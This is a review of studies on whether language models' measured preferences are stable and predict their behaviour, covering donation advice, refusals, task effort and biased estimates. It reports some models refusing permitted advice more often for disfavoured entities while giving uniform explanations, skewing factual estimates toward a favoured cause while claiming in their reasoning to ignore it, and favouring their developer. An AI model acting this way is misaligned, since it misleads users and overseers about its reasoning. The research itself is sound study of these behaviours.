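Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran a larger test on Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to every option on a list. Jev had to classify texts, so the test concerned correct answers rather than preferences. Adding one option typically changed the odds between the right label and its strongest rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, even when the new option received almost no probability. When options from unrelated subjects were added to bring the list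 to 255, the factor was about 2.8.

They also tested a version of the kennel problem by adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer. Under Luce's rule, the right answer's probability should have fallen from 66% to about 49%. It fell only to 64%, so the paraphrase took most of its share from the original wrong answer.

Rajput and colleagues tested a small Qwen language model that read all the options in its prompt, as a model does in a direct ranking. Adding one option changed the model's odds by a factor of two to three. A model that scored each option separately showed almost no change. The results suggest that listing options together makes the odds depend on which other options are present, though the two models also differed in other ways. Survey questions can show the same problem. In an example from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a model asked about family gives 84% to "very important"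 and 7% to "not very important". Removing the rarely chosen answer "not at all important" changes these figures to 75% and 15%.

A researcher can test independence in direct rankings with overlapping lists. Under Plackett-Luce, the chance that Clearwell ranks above Harbour is the same in every list that contains both. Suppose a model ranks them 100 times alongside two food banks and 100 times alongside two dog charities, and Clearwell ranks higher 70 times in one set and 50 in the other. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be chance. The lists should have the same length and be shuffled before each ranking, or errors from length and position could produce the gap.

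No published study appears to have run this test on models' preferences among entities. Slama and colleagues used the same 36 entities, from a set of 72, in every ranking. A second random selection of 36 would share about 18 entities with the first. If the order of those 18 agreed as well between the two lists as between repetitions of one list, the other entities on the list would have little effect on that order.

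The right answer to some questions depends on which options are listed. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) gives the example of choosing a median, which is 5 in the set 2, 5, 8 but 2 in the set 2, 5, 1. The best choice of three charities that complement one another also depends on the list. Asking which charity does the most good is different, because adding a dog shelter to the list doesn't change how much good a well does.

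### Unrelated text and superficial changes

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave outcomes the same scores under changes that should not matter. They translated the questions and outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They also altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, introduced typing errors, and reworded the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?" For each kind of change, they correlated the outcomes' average scores between versions and reported strong agreement in both models. They reported the same for changes to the option labels and the temperature.

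To test whether unrelated text changes the model's preferences, the researchers put the preference question after a long software task. The prompt contained a bug report, part of a program and the model's proposed fix, and then asked, for example, whether the model preferred saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion or saving a child from a terminal illness. The scores again correlated highly with those from the question asked without the software task. The researchers also tracked the scores of seven outcomes as they revealed the software material in ten stages. For GPT-4o mini, the slopes of the fitted trends were between −0.06 and 0.07.

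These checks are good evidence that the broad order of preferences does not depend on one phrasing or on English. However, they covered only two related models from 2024 and used random scores as the baseline. Any model that reliably prefers obviously good outcomes to obviously bad ones would beat that baseline.

Individual scores can also change even when the overall correlation is high. By the formula used earlier for pairs and rankings, a correlation of 0.99 still means that about 4.5% of pairs are in the opposite order, or some 5,600 pairs among 500 outcomes. The correlation would also be 0.99 if 499 outcomes kept the same score and one moved from the average to three standard deviations above it. Anyone interested in one country or religion therefore has to check its score in each version as well as the overall correlation.

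### Choosing for a different purpose

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* compared superficial changes with a change in the model's task. It asked five models to choose between 15 countries on six traits, such as which has cooler people or is more democratic. In one condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the others, the model had to make the choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering.

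For each trait, the researchers tested whether two contexts produced different choices across the country pairs. In Llama 3.3 70B, 22 of 60 comparisons showed a significant difference. Paraphrasing the prompt produced 3 significant differences out of 30, and changing the temperature produced 8 out of 150. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 3, 1.5 and 7.5, respectively. Temperature therefore had no detectable effect on the choices, paraphrasing had at most a small one, and the purpose of the task had a clear one.

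The study also repeated Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, using 50 outcomes. The average Spearman correlation between contexts was 0.96, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one of the ten pairs of contexts. When each pair was counted separately, 21.9% of the results were significant, and outcomes moved 2.5 places on average. The order within a subject was less stable. For outcomes about human life, the average correlation between the two most different contexts was only 0.71.

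Exchange rates, the ratios between two outcomes' scores, changed more across the five contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of these ratios are unstable because they divide by a score near zero. When the denominator was always the score for receiving $1 million, the average change was a factor of 1.92, which is still too large to treat a single exchange rate as a property of the model.

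On subjective traits, all five models leaned further towards wealthy countries than they did on average when asked the plain question, without a context, and further towards poorer ones when writing a video script. The plain question is therefore another context rather than a neutral baseline. But a model writing a video script may be choosing what suits the audience, and the experiment can't separate this from a change in the model's own leaning.

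### News outlets, journals and shops

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, studied preferences among sources of information in 12 models from six providers. They used news outlets, 50 journals and conferences from five research fields, and 70 online shopping platforms. For each group, they elicited preferences in two ways:

- In the direct method, the model saw two sources and picked the better one, judged by journalistic standards, the quality of published papers, or reliability and product quality.
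- In the indirect method, the model saw two items with the same meaning, such as two versions of a news story, each labelled with a different source. It picked the better item, so a consistent leaning had to come from the label.

The researchers controlled for the order of the options and scored each source by the share of comparisons it won. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 like Spearman's ρ.

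Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with one another. Agreement between the direct and indirect rankings varied widely between models and kinds of source, and the direct method usually produced more extreme preferences. A model's answer about which outlet is better therefore does not reliably predict which outlet's story it will select.

The topic also affected the models' choices. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% when it was computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Topic had less effect on the choice of news outlets, perhaps because most outlets cover a wide range of topics.

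A medical journal is a better source on medicine than on computer vision, so these changes show that the choice depends on the topic, which a single ranking of journals leaves out. They don't show that the models lack preferences. In other cases, the context should not have mattered. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name, but only 53% under its handle on the social network X. Models also treated the year a source was established differently from the equivalent age in years. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured sources with fewer followers when asked directly, and sources with more followers in the indirect test.

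Khan, Amani and colleagues then used real news. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet labels, the choices shifted with the labels, and articles from right-leaning outlets were chosen more often under other outlets' names. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

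Instructions worked better when they named something to look for. GPT-4.1 Nano, choosing among sellers on Amazon, picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. It picked the fastest delivery 53.9% of the time without guidance and 69.3% when told to focus on speed. A preference can therefore persist when a model is asked in general terms to be neutral, yet change when the model is told what to prioritize.

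### A different persona

A persona can change a model's preferences more than a topic does. Mazeika and colleagues opened their prompt with a line such as "You are Joe Biden" and compared the scores of different simulated politicians. The scores for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13.

Gilg and colleagues looked for the source of such changes inside Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The models chose which of two tasks to carry out, with each pair drawn from a pool of 6,000. The researchers used these choices to fit a score to each task, then trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict the scores. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

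Gemma's scores under an "evil" persona correlated at −0.146 with its scores as the default assistant. The probe trained on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's scores with a correlation of 0.243, whereas a probe that detected only what the assistant would choose should have failed. It also rated harmless tasks above harmful ones for the assistant and reversed that order for the evil persona. A similar probe trained on a separate model's representation of the text did not show this reversal, so the wording of the prompt alone probably doesn't explain it.

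So part of the internal machinery seems to track whatever the active persona prefers. Steering along the probe's direction, which shifted the default assistant's choices in the earlier test, also worked under six persona prompts, moving the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95% on average. In their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Gilg and colleagues describe the preference representation as "largely shared" across personas. In the later version of the paper, they say more cautiously that some preference information transfers, which fits the evidence better. A correlation of 0.243 is weak, the steering did not work on Qwen, and a probe trained on Qwen's default assistant gave almost no information about a version trained to be sadistic.

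Not every persona overturns a model's preferences. Slama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that found stable value orientations under various persona prompts. *More Than Just Style* (2026) trained models towards one personality and then prompted them to adopt the opposite one. The effect of the training persisted in 73.9% of 138 comparisons, and the prompt reversed it in the other 26.1%. The outcome probably depends on how far the persona is from the default and on what the questions are about. A company that gives a model a new name, character and instructions therefore can't assume that the default assistant's scores apply to its product. It would have to repeat the measurement with those instructions in the prompt.

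## Do measured preferences predict what a model does?

A model's measured preferences predict very well which charity it will recommend to a donor, but they hardly predict how well it will do a task that would benefit a charity. The main studies measured preferences and behaviour in separate sessions.

### Donation advice

In one test by Slama and colleagues, a user who has just won $1,000 in a lottery names two entities and asks which should get the money. They asked all five models about every pair and scored the answers as they had for preferences. The donation scores had a Spearman correlation with the preference scores of 0.94 for one model, 0.96 for another and 0.98 for the other three. By the approximation used earlier, a correlation of 0.98 means that the two sets of scores order about 6% of pairs differently.

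In another test, the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities. The correlation between each entity's median amount over five answers and its preference score was 0.80 for one model and 0.90 or 0.91 for the rest. At a correlation of 0.80, the amounts and the scores put about 20% of entity pairs in opposite orders.

The correlations don't show how much more money a model gives to the entities it prefers. An equal split would give each entity about $2,800, and the correlation would be the same whether the favourite received $3,000 or $30,000. The models also couldn't choose an equal split, because the prompt asked for a different amount for each entity, with more for the "more useful" ones. In the paired version, the user conceded that the decision was subjective. Slama and colleagues note that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

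### Refusals

The same study tested whether models decline to advise more often when the entities have low scores. For this test, the researchers removed the opening text that had discouraged refusals and asked about every pair three times in each order. They counted the attempts each question took to get a valid answer, up to 100, and recorded 101 if none of the 100 was valid. They added up the attempts for each entity over all its pairs.

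Entities with lower preference scores needed more attempts in all five models, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. For one model, 37% of the questions reached the limit on attempts, so the true number of attempts could be much higher. When the researchers left out the unanswered questions, the other four models showed the same pattern.

A regression on individual pairs gives a clearer picture of when models refuse. For the model that the researchers call C, the result was

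attempts = constant − 2.96 L₁ − 3.15 L₂ + 2.80 L₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the two entities' preference scores in standard deviations from the average. If both entities are one standard deviation below average, the formula predicts about 9 more attempts than for two average entities. If both are one above, it predicts about 3 fewer. But it also predicts about 3 fewer if one is above and the other below. A model can answer such a question by recommending the entity with the higher score, whereas two low-scoring entities leave it with no comfortable recommendation.

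The formula accounts for only 11% of the variation in attempts for model C, and the equivalent formulas for the five models account for 5% to 31%. The correlations also don't prove that a low preference causes refusals. A controversial entity might get a low score because its critics appear often in the training text, and might separately trigger a trained habit of staying neutral.

Three models' reasons for refusing also varied with the scores. They said the choice was a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the lowest-scoring quarter of entities, and in 96% to 99% of those involving the highest-scoring quarter. They cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals for the lowest quarter and almost never for the highest. A fourth model cited neutrality in about 90% of refusals regardless of the entities' scores, so a user could not have guessed from its explanations that it refused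 more often for some entities than for others.

### Free choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the answers a model gives in its own words match the scores from its paired comparisons. One question asked which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston the model would save from a fire. They measured how often the model chose the option with the highest score. Larger models did so more often, and the largest did so more than 60% of the time.

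This shows that the scores carry over from A/B questions to open ones, but the largest models still named a lower-scoring option in up to 40% of cases. The measure doesn't distinguish a close second from the worst option on the list. If two paintings have almost equal scores, a model that follows its scores perfectly will still name the second one nearly half the time. A high share of matches could also come from a model always naming the museum's most famous painting, if fame had decided the paired comparisons too. The open questions measure only stated preferences, since the model just says which painting to save.

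*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what a model does. The researchers asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, they showed the models pairs of tasks and told them to choose one and carry it out. The researchers stopped the output just before the work began, but the prompt gave no sign that they would. In every model, a higher rating made a task more likely to be chosen. In the model where ratings and choices were least closely related, a 30-point lead corresponds to choosing the higher-rated task at least 62% of the time. When a model picked the same task on both of two tries, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

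Preferences can also affect choices that are supposed to ignore them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities, such as a hike or a hunting trip, from 0 to 100. In new sessions, a user described a group of friends who couldn't agree on a plan and asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an activity's rating correlated at 0.82 with how often the model picked it.

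Giving GPT-5.5 a clock reading as a source of randomness reduced the correlation only to 0.53. The model often decided what the reading meant after seeing it, so it could choose the activity it had rated higher. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The preference ratings may partly reflect which activity would be better for the friends, because the models' separate ratings of that correlated strongly with their own preferences. However, the preferences usually explained the choices better.

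These choices depend mainly on how a model compares two options. Measured preferences predict behaviour less well when several aims conflict. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 15 kinds of simple choice from behavioural economics and psychology, such as how to divide tokens with another player. They used the answers to estimate how much weight each model put on its own payoff, the other player's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs, and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims competed, including one about sharing a limited resource.

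The weights from the simple choices did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. Abels and colleagues made this comparison on the final round, when no later moves remained to plan for, so poor planning can't explain the mismatch. A statistical model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, but it included habits, such as repeating the previous move, as well as preferences, and both may have contributed to its success. Most of the preferences came from personas assigned in the prompts, which makes the study a weaker guide to the attitudes a model already had.

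### Accuracy on tasks

Slama and colleagues tested performance with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. In their prompt, a user in a competition needs help with the last question and promises to donate the $1,000 prize to a named entity. They used the same questions for every entity, so difficulty did not vary between entities. The table shows how the preference scores correlated with each kind of behaviour. For refusals, a positive figure means the model refused more often for entities with lower scores.

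| Model | Donation choice between two | Division of $100,000 | Refusal to advise on donations | BoolQ accuracy, 9,427 questions | BoolQ accuracy, 3,270 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.07 |

Models B and C answered slightly more accurately for entities they preferred. Model D was less accurate for entities it preferred, but on the larger set this result missed the preset threshold for significance. Models A and E showed no clear relationship. The researchers had also decided in advance that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

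Model C's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about one extra correct answer in 150 questions. The correlation can still be as high as 0.64 because each entity's accuracy is based on thousands of answers, enough to order even tiny differences fairly consistently. Models B and C also answered correctly more often when a question had a beneficiary than when it had none, and this difference may have been larger than the one between preferred and less preferred beneficiaries.

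Refusals on BoolQ were just as mixed. Model C refused more often for entities with low scores (a correlation of 0.69), while model D refused more often for entities with high scores (−0.54). Model E showed no significant effect, and models A and B never refused. Model C sometimes objected that helping would be cheating, and did so more often for less preferred entities, even though the competition was the same for all entities.

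The researchers then tested the models on tasks that take many steps and require tools: 53 problems from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 16 cybersecurity challenges from Cybench. To limit the cost, they used only each model's five most preferred and five least preferred entities, with five runs per task and entity. No model did significantly better for one group than for the other.

These results make large differences in performance unlikely, but they are weak evidence that the effect disappears on harder tasks. If a model succeeds in 80% of runs and the runs are independent, an experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 8 on Cybench. It would almost certainly miss an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

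Nahum and colleagues found a stronger relationship between ratings and performance. A language model judge scored responses higher on tasks that models rated as more motivating, with an average correlation of 0.33. But the tasks varied. Models gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining code and low ones to tasks such as counting to a billion, which no model can finish in one response. They may therefore have given low ratings to tasks they expected to do poorly. To find out whether a preference motivates a model, a researcher has to keep the task the same and change only who or what benefits.

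### Rewards for good writing

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes the most direct test of this kind. Seven language models chose between outcomes in four groups: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving the lives of people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. The researchers fitted a Thurstone model to the choices within each group, which gave each outcome a score. The scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every language model in every group.

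The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompts presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. For every comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. For example, the outcome might be saving 1,000 people of one religion in one version and saving one person of another religion in the other.

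Three language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the rewards. They read the texts in both orders and could declare a tie, and the majority decided the result. The researchers collected 8,400 comparisons and excluded ties from the win rates. They also ran several other comparisons to check that the tasks and judges could reveal a difference.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
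|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| High-ranked outcome against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7% to 51.4% |
| Appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

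The high-ranked outcome did not reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Its win rates for the four tasks ranged from 47.9% for translations to 53.8% for grant abstracts. The judges declared a tie in 54% of the comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the overall win rate from 51.2% to about 50.6%.

A direct appeal for effort, by contrast, improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also changed features that a program can count, such as the length of incident reports, which grew by about 66 words with the appeal and by fewer than two with the high-ranked outcome. The models could therefore write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the improvement. The high-ranked outcomes did no better than the version without an appeal, which promised money for a children's hospital.

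A larger gap between the two outcomes' scores did not clearly change how often the high-ranked side won. Each additional unit of the gap multiplied its odds of winning by 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.14. The tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps had a win rate of 57.3%, but the rate did not rise steadily across the other nine tenths. Letting the models reason before writing essays produced no effect either. In a separate test on LiveCodeBench programming problems, models solved 57.7% when the reward was a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% when it was a low-ranked one and 57.3% when there was no reward.

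The prompts may have made the rewards easy to ignore, because they told the models not to mention the sponsor or the funding and to concentrate solely on the topic. But stating a harmful outcome did lower the quality of the writing in the same competition format. The researchers chose these harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to reject them, and they removed outright refusals before the analysis.

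The study also did not score the harmful outcomes alongside the others, so scores might predict quality on a list that ran from saving lives to causing serious harm. For ordinary outcomes, the 95% interval includes win rates up to 53.6%, which would be a small effect. The researchers conclude more broadly that preferences measured this way are not "desires" that motivate a model as similar preferences motivate people and animals. Their results support this for seven models and a few kinds of task. Because of the cost, they did not test the strongest models available.

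Promises to the model itself have had similarly uneven effects. When Nahum and colleagues began a prompt with an offer of $1,000 for success, models gave the task a higher motivation rating and chose it more often over another task, but their work improved only in some combinations of model and prompt. Telling a model that its effort was pointless reliably made its responses worse.

### Persistence and biased estimates

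In one experiment in *Value Leakage*, effort does seem to follow preferences. Betley and colleagues gave a model access to a Bitcoin wallet and told it to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient. The tool for sending money always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times the model tried before giving up. In separate sessions, the model rated from 0 to 100 how much it would like $10 to go to each recipient. Across recipients, the ratings correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

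These correlations are imprecise because the experiment had only 15 recipients. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 0.8. For Claude and Gemini, persistence also depended on who chose the recipient. They tried hardest when the prompt let them choose, harder even than when it named the recipients they tended to choose. In 68% of those free-choice runs, Gemini kept trying until the researchers stopped it after 300 turns.

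Another experiment tested whether a good cause could change a model's answer to a factual question. A user asked for the most accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, while an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad cause. The threshold was the model's median estimate when no donation was involved, so an unbiased model would favour each cause half the time. The estimates from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the good cause about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the donation, while revising the estimate until it favoured the good cause.

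The effect persisted when the prompt replaced "good cause" with UNICEF. It was at or near its strongest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend might have to run 200 metres naked. But this experiment did not measure preferences separately, so it can't show that a higher score for a charity produces a larger bias. The experiments in which Claude gave more favourable answers when a question mentioned Anthropic, its developer, have the same limitation, because Betley and colleagues inferred the preference for Anthropic from the biased answers.

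### Do the results conflict?

The giraffe experiment is compatible with the finding that rewards don't improve writing. A model could help a cause in the giraffe question by changing one number, while in the writing competition it could do so only by producing a better text. Nobody knows the right answer to the giraffe question well enough to rule out a higher or lower number. BoolQ questions have a correct answer, so a preference can influence the response much less. The outcomes also differed more in the bet, where one cause was good and the other bad.

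The bitcoin experiment is harder to reconcile with the writing competition, because the instruction stayed the same and effort changed with the recipient. But sending the money directly benefits the recipient, whereas writing an essay is unrelated to the outcome that the sponsor will fund. The recipients included charities but also political parties, some of which GPT-5.5 nearly always refused to pay. The researchers excluded outright refusals, but a model with reservations about a recipient might try once or twice and then stop. Low persistence would then be a mild form of refusal. The worse writing for harmful outcomes could have the same cause.

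Betley and colleagues also tested stronger models than those in the writing competition, and preferences might affect effort only in stronger models. Running the writing competition on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would test this. So would a version of the bitcoin experiment in which the recipient is always the same harmless shop, but the charity rewarded for a successful payment varies. If persistence still followed the model's ratings of the charities, reluctance to pay a particular recipient could not explain it.

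### Why advice follows the scores when effort doesn't

Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the effect of preferences on performance. Developers train models to do a user's task well, and this pressure could outweigh any preference about who benefits. Appeals for effort improved the models' writing, so training doesn't already make them do their best every time. But it may have taught them to adjust their effort in response to instructions, regardless of who benefits. If so, models with less of this training should work harder for the entities they prefer, but none of these experiments compared models with different amounts of it.

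Alternatively, models may have little to suppress. The scores may summarise what a model has learned to associate with each entity, such as praise or scandal, without giving it any reason to work for the entity's benefit. Such associations can directly affect answers when a model is asked to pick, recommend or judge something, but they have no obvious way to improve an essay on an unrelated topic. This explanation fits the strong results for advice, the biased random picks and the failure of rewards to improve writing. It fits the bitcoin experiment less well, unless the differences in persistence come from reluctance about certain recipients.

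Experiments on a model's internal activity could help decide between these explanations. Gilg and colleagues changed which task a model chose by strengthening or weakening one direction in that activity. A researcher could strengthen the same direction on the description of a reward while the model writes. If the writing improved, the model would have a mechanism linking preference to effort that ordinary prompts don't activate. If only the model's choices changed, that would favour the view that the scores don't reflect anything that motivates the model.

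A simpler explanation for the strong advice results is that the donation question nearly repeats the preference question. The preference prompt asked which entity has the most positive impact, and most people would choose where to donate on the same basis. The donation choices agreed with the paired preferences more closely than the direct rankings did (0.91 to 0.92), although the rankings were meant to measure the same preferences. Part of that gap may come from the smaller number of rankings and entities, but the two paired prompts also share a format and ask for the same kind of reply.

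Despite the similarity, the advice can still be harmful, because a donor who gives no criterion will receive a recommendation based on the model's own ordering and may not realise it. But the similarity means that the correlation is weak evidence about whether a preference would override what the donor wants. A researcher could test this by telling the model that the donor cares only about animal welfare, then asking it to choose between Clearwell Trust and the dog charity Second Kennel. A model that follows the donor's aim should recommend Second Kennel regardless of the two charities' preference scores. If it recommended Clearwell more often the further ahead Clearwell was in those scores, the preference would be changing the advice against the donor's stated wishes.

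## Which method predicts behaviour better?

No published study appears to have compared how well paired comparisons and direct rankings predict the same behaviour. Slama and colleagues collected most of the data needed for this, but in their February 2026 preprint they correlated behaviour only with the scores from pairs. The "preference rankings" that they say predict donation advice are the entities' places in the paired scores, not the lists that the models wrote out. The abstract of the journal version doesn't mention a comparison between the methods either. They report there that all five models gave advice in line with their own preferences to simulated users whose priorities matched or conflicted with those preferences.

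The answer has practical value because rankings require far fewer responses from the model. If five ranked lists predicted advice as well as 12,780 paired answers, few researchers would have a reason to collect the pairs.

### What the published figures already rule out

The ranking and the division of $100,000 each covered 36 entities. If these were the same 36, the missing correlations could be calculated without any new queries. The published correlations already limit what they could be. If rankings correlate with pairs at a, and pairs correlate with a behaviour at b, the correlation between rankings and the behaviour must lie between

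ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

This holds for Spearman correlations because they are ordinary correlations between ranks. For model C, a is 0.91, which gives these results:

| Predictor | Choice between two recipients | Division of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from pairs | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Direct ranking | Between 0.81 and 0.97 | Between 0.64 and 1.00 |

The first column applies the figure of 0.98, which comes from 72 entities, to the 36 in the ranking. If the figure holds for those 36, pairs must predict this model's paired advice better than the ranking does. But the ranking could be much better or much worse than pairs at predicting how the model divides the money.

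### Shared-format bias

Paired comparisons may predict paired advice so well partly because the two questions look alike. Agreement that comes from a shared question format, rather than from the attitude both measures are meant to reflect, is called *shared-format bias*.

The two paired prompts are very similar. Each contains two entity names, an instruction to reply with only a name, a statement that the matter is subjective, and the opening words of the answer. In the preference prompt, the user even asks for the name "I should choose", as if wanting advice. By contrast, the prompt for dividing the money lists all 36 entities together and requires a different amount for each, so the reply is a complete order, much like a direct ranking.

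A simple model shows how this could affect the correlations. Suppose that 85% of the variance in every measure comes from the attitude, 10% from habits tied to the format and 5% from noise. Two measures then correlate at 0.95 if they have the same format, because they share both the attitude and the habits, and at 0.85 if they have different formats. The table uses invented figures to compare this case with one where format has no effect and pairs are the more accurate measure.

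| Explanation | Pairs and paired advice | Pairs and division | Ranking and paired advice | Ranking and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared format | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Pairs more accurate | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

In both cases, paired comparisons predict paired advice better than they predict the division, the pattern Slama and colleagues found. Only the two ranking columns distinguish the explanations. Adding the two same-format correlations, subtracting the two mixed-format ones and halving the result gives 0.10 in the first row, which is the share of variance due to format, and almost zero in the second.

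Noise could also explain the published pattern. Each entity's paired advice score comes from 355 answers, while its median amount comes from five. If the amounts had a reliability of 0.85, even a perfect predictor would be expected to correlate with them at only about 0.92, so noise would account for most of a fall from 0.98 to 0.90. The criterion also changed, from "positive impact" to giving more to "more useful" entities.

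There is some evidence of format habits. In *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, the same paired choices gave scores of different sizes depending on whether the model answered freely or in a fixed structure. Slama and colleagues used uneven option orders for both paired questions, which may also have added to the agreement.

A measure that shares its format with the behaviour is useful to someone who only wants to predict that kind of answer. A company that wants to know which of two charities its assistant will name should use paired comparisons. The bias from the shared format matters when someone takes the higher correlation between paired comparisons and behaviour as proof that they measure the underlying attitude better.

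### Letting models decline to choose

Changing which answers a prompt allows can change predictions by far more than the difference between 0.98 and 0.90. Mahajan and colleagues showed this by comparing two rankings of 16 values for each of 24 models. Earlier researchers had taken the values, which include truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

The stated ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values should take priority. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders and in five wordings, then ranked the values by the share of decisive answers they won. The revealed ranking came from 3,000 written dilemmas, such as one in which the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each dilemma offered two actions, and a language model had labelled the values that supported each one. Each choice counted as a win for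 the values supporting the chosen action and a loss for those supporting the other. The researchers used these results to calculate Elo ratings, then ranked the values from 1 to 16.

The researchers used both forced choices and an expanded format that also allowed "equal" and "it depends". They left all neutral answers out of the rankings, although these made up between 48% and 100% of a model's answers to the stated-preference questions in the expanded format.

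| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings | Relation of that correlation to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Expanded | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

The last column covers the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. When only the stated-preference questions allowed neutral answers, more capable models chose actions that agreed more closely with the values they endorsed.

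Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to neutral answers, which they say filter out weak preferences. If a model has no real preference between creativity and adaptability, forcing it to choose adds an arbitrary result to the ranking. This is plausible, but the wording may also have contributed. The expanded questions ask which value should win in a conflict, which is what the dilemmas test. One of the original wordings asks which value is more important to uphold. If the forced questions kept the original wordings, the expanded questions differed from them in both wording and the option of a neutral answer.

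The collapse in the last row is harder to interpret. If a model gives a neutral answer to 95% of the dilemmas, only 150 of the 3,000 remain to rank 16 values, and the values are no longer compared against similar sets of other values. The low correlation could be due to too little data rather than no link between values and actions. To check, a researcher could delete forced answers at random until the same number remained. If the correlation stayed high, the amount of data would not explain the collapse.

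The models also differed greatly in how often they declined to choose. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly kept choosing, while versions of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. The researchers excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers from the correlations, so the three rows don't necessarily describe the same set of models.

Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and told it always to follow the higher-ranked value. If the stated ranking described the model's preferences, its choices should then have matched the ranking more closely. A few models, including Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B, improved modestly, but many became less consistent with their rankings, and the Claude models consistently got worse. One possible reason is that the instructions did not say which values each action supported, so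 a model that matched actions to values differently from the labels could follow its ranking and still appear to break it.

Both rankings in this study come from choices between two options, so they can't show whether paired comparisons or direct rankings predict behaviour better. A fair comparison of the two methods has to treat neutral answers the same way in both, so if the paired prompt allows "equal", the ranking prompt should allow ties.

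### Stated costs and inferred costs

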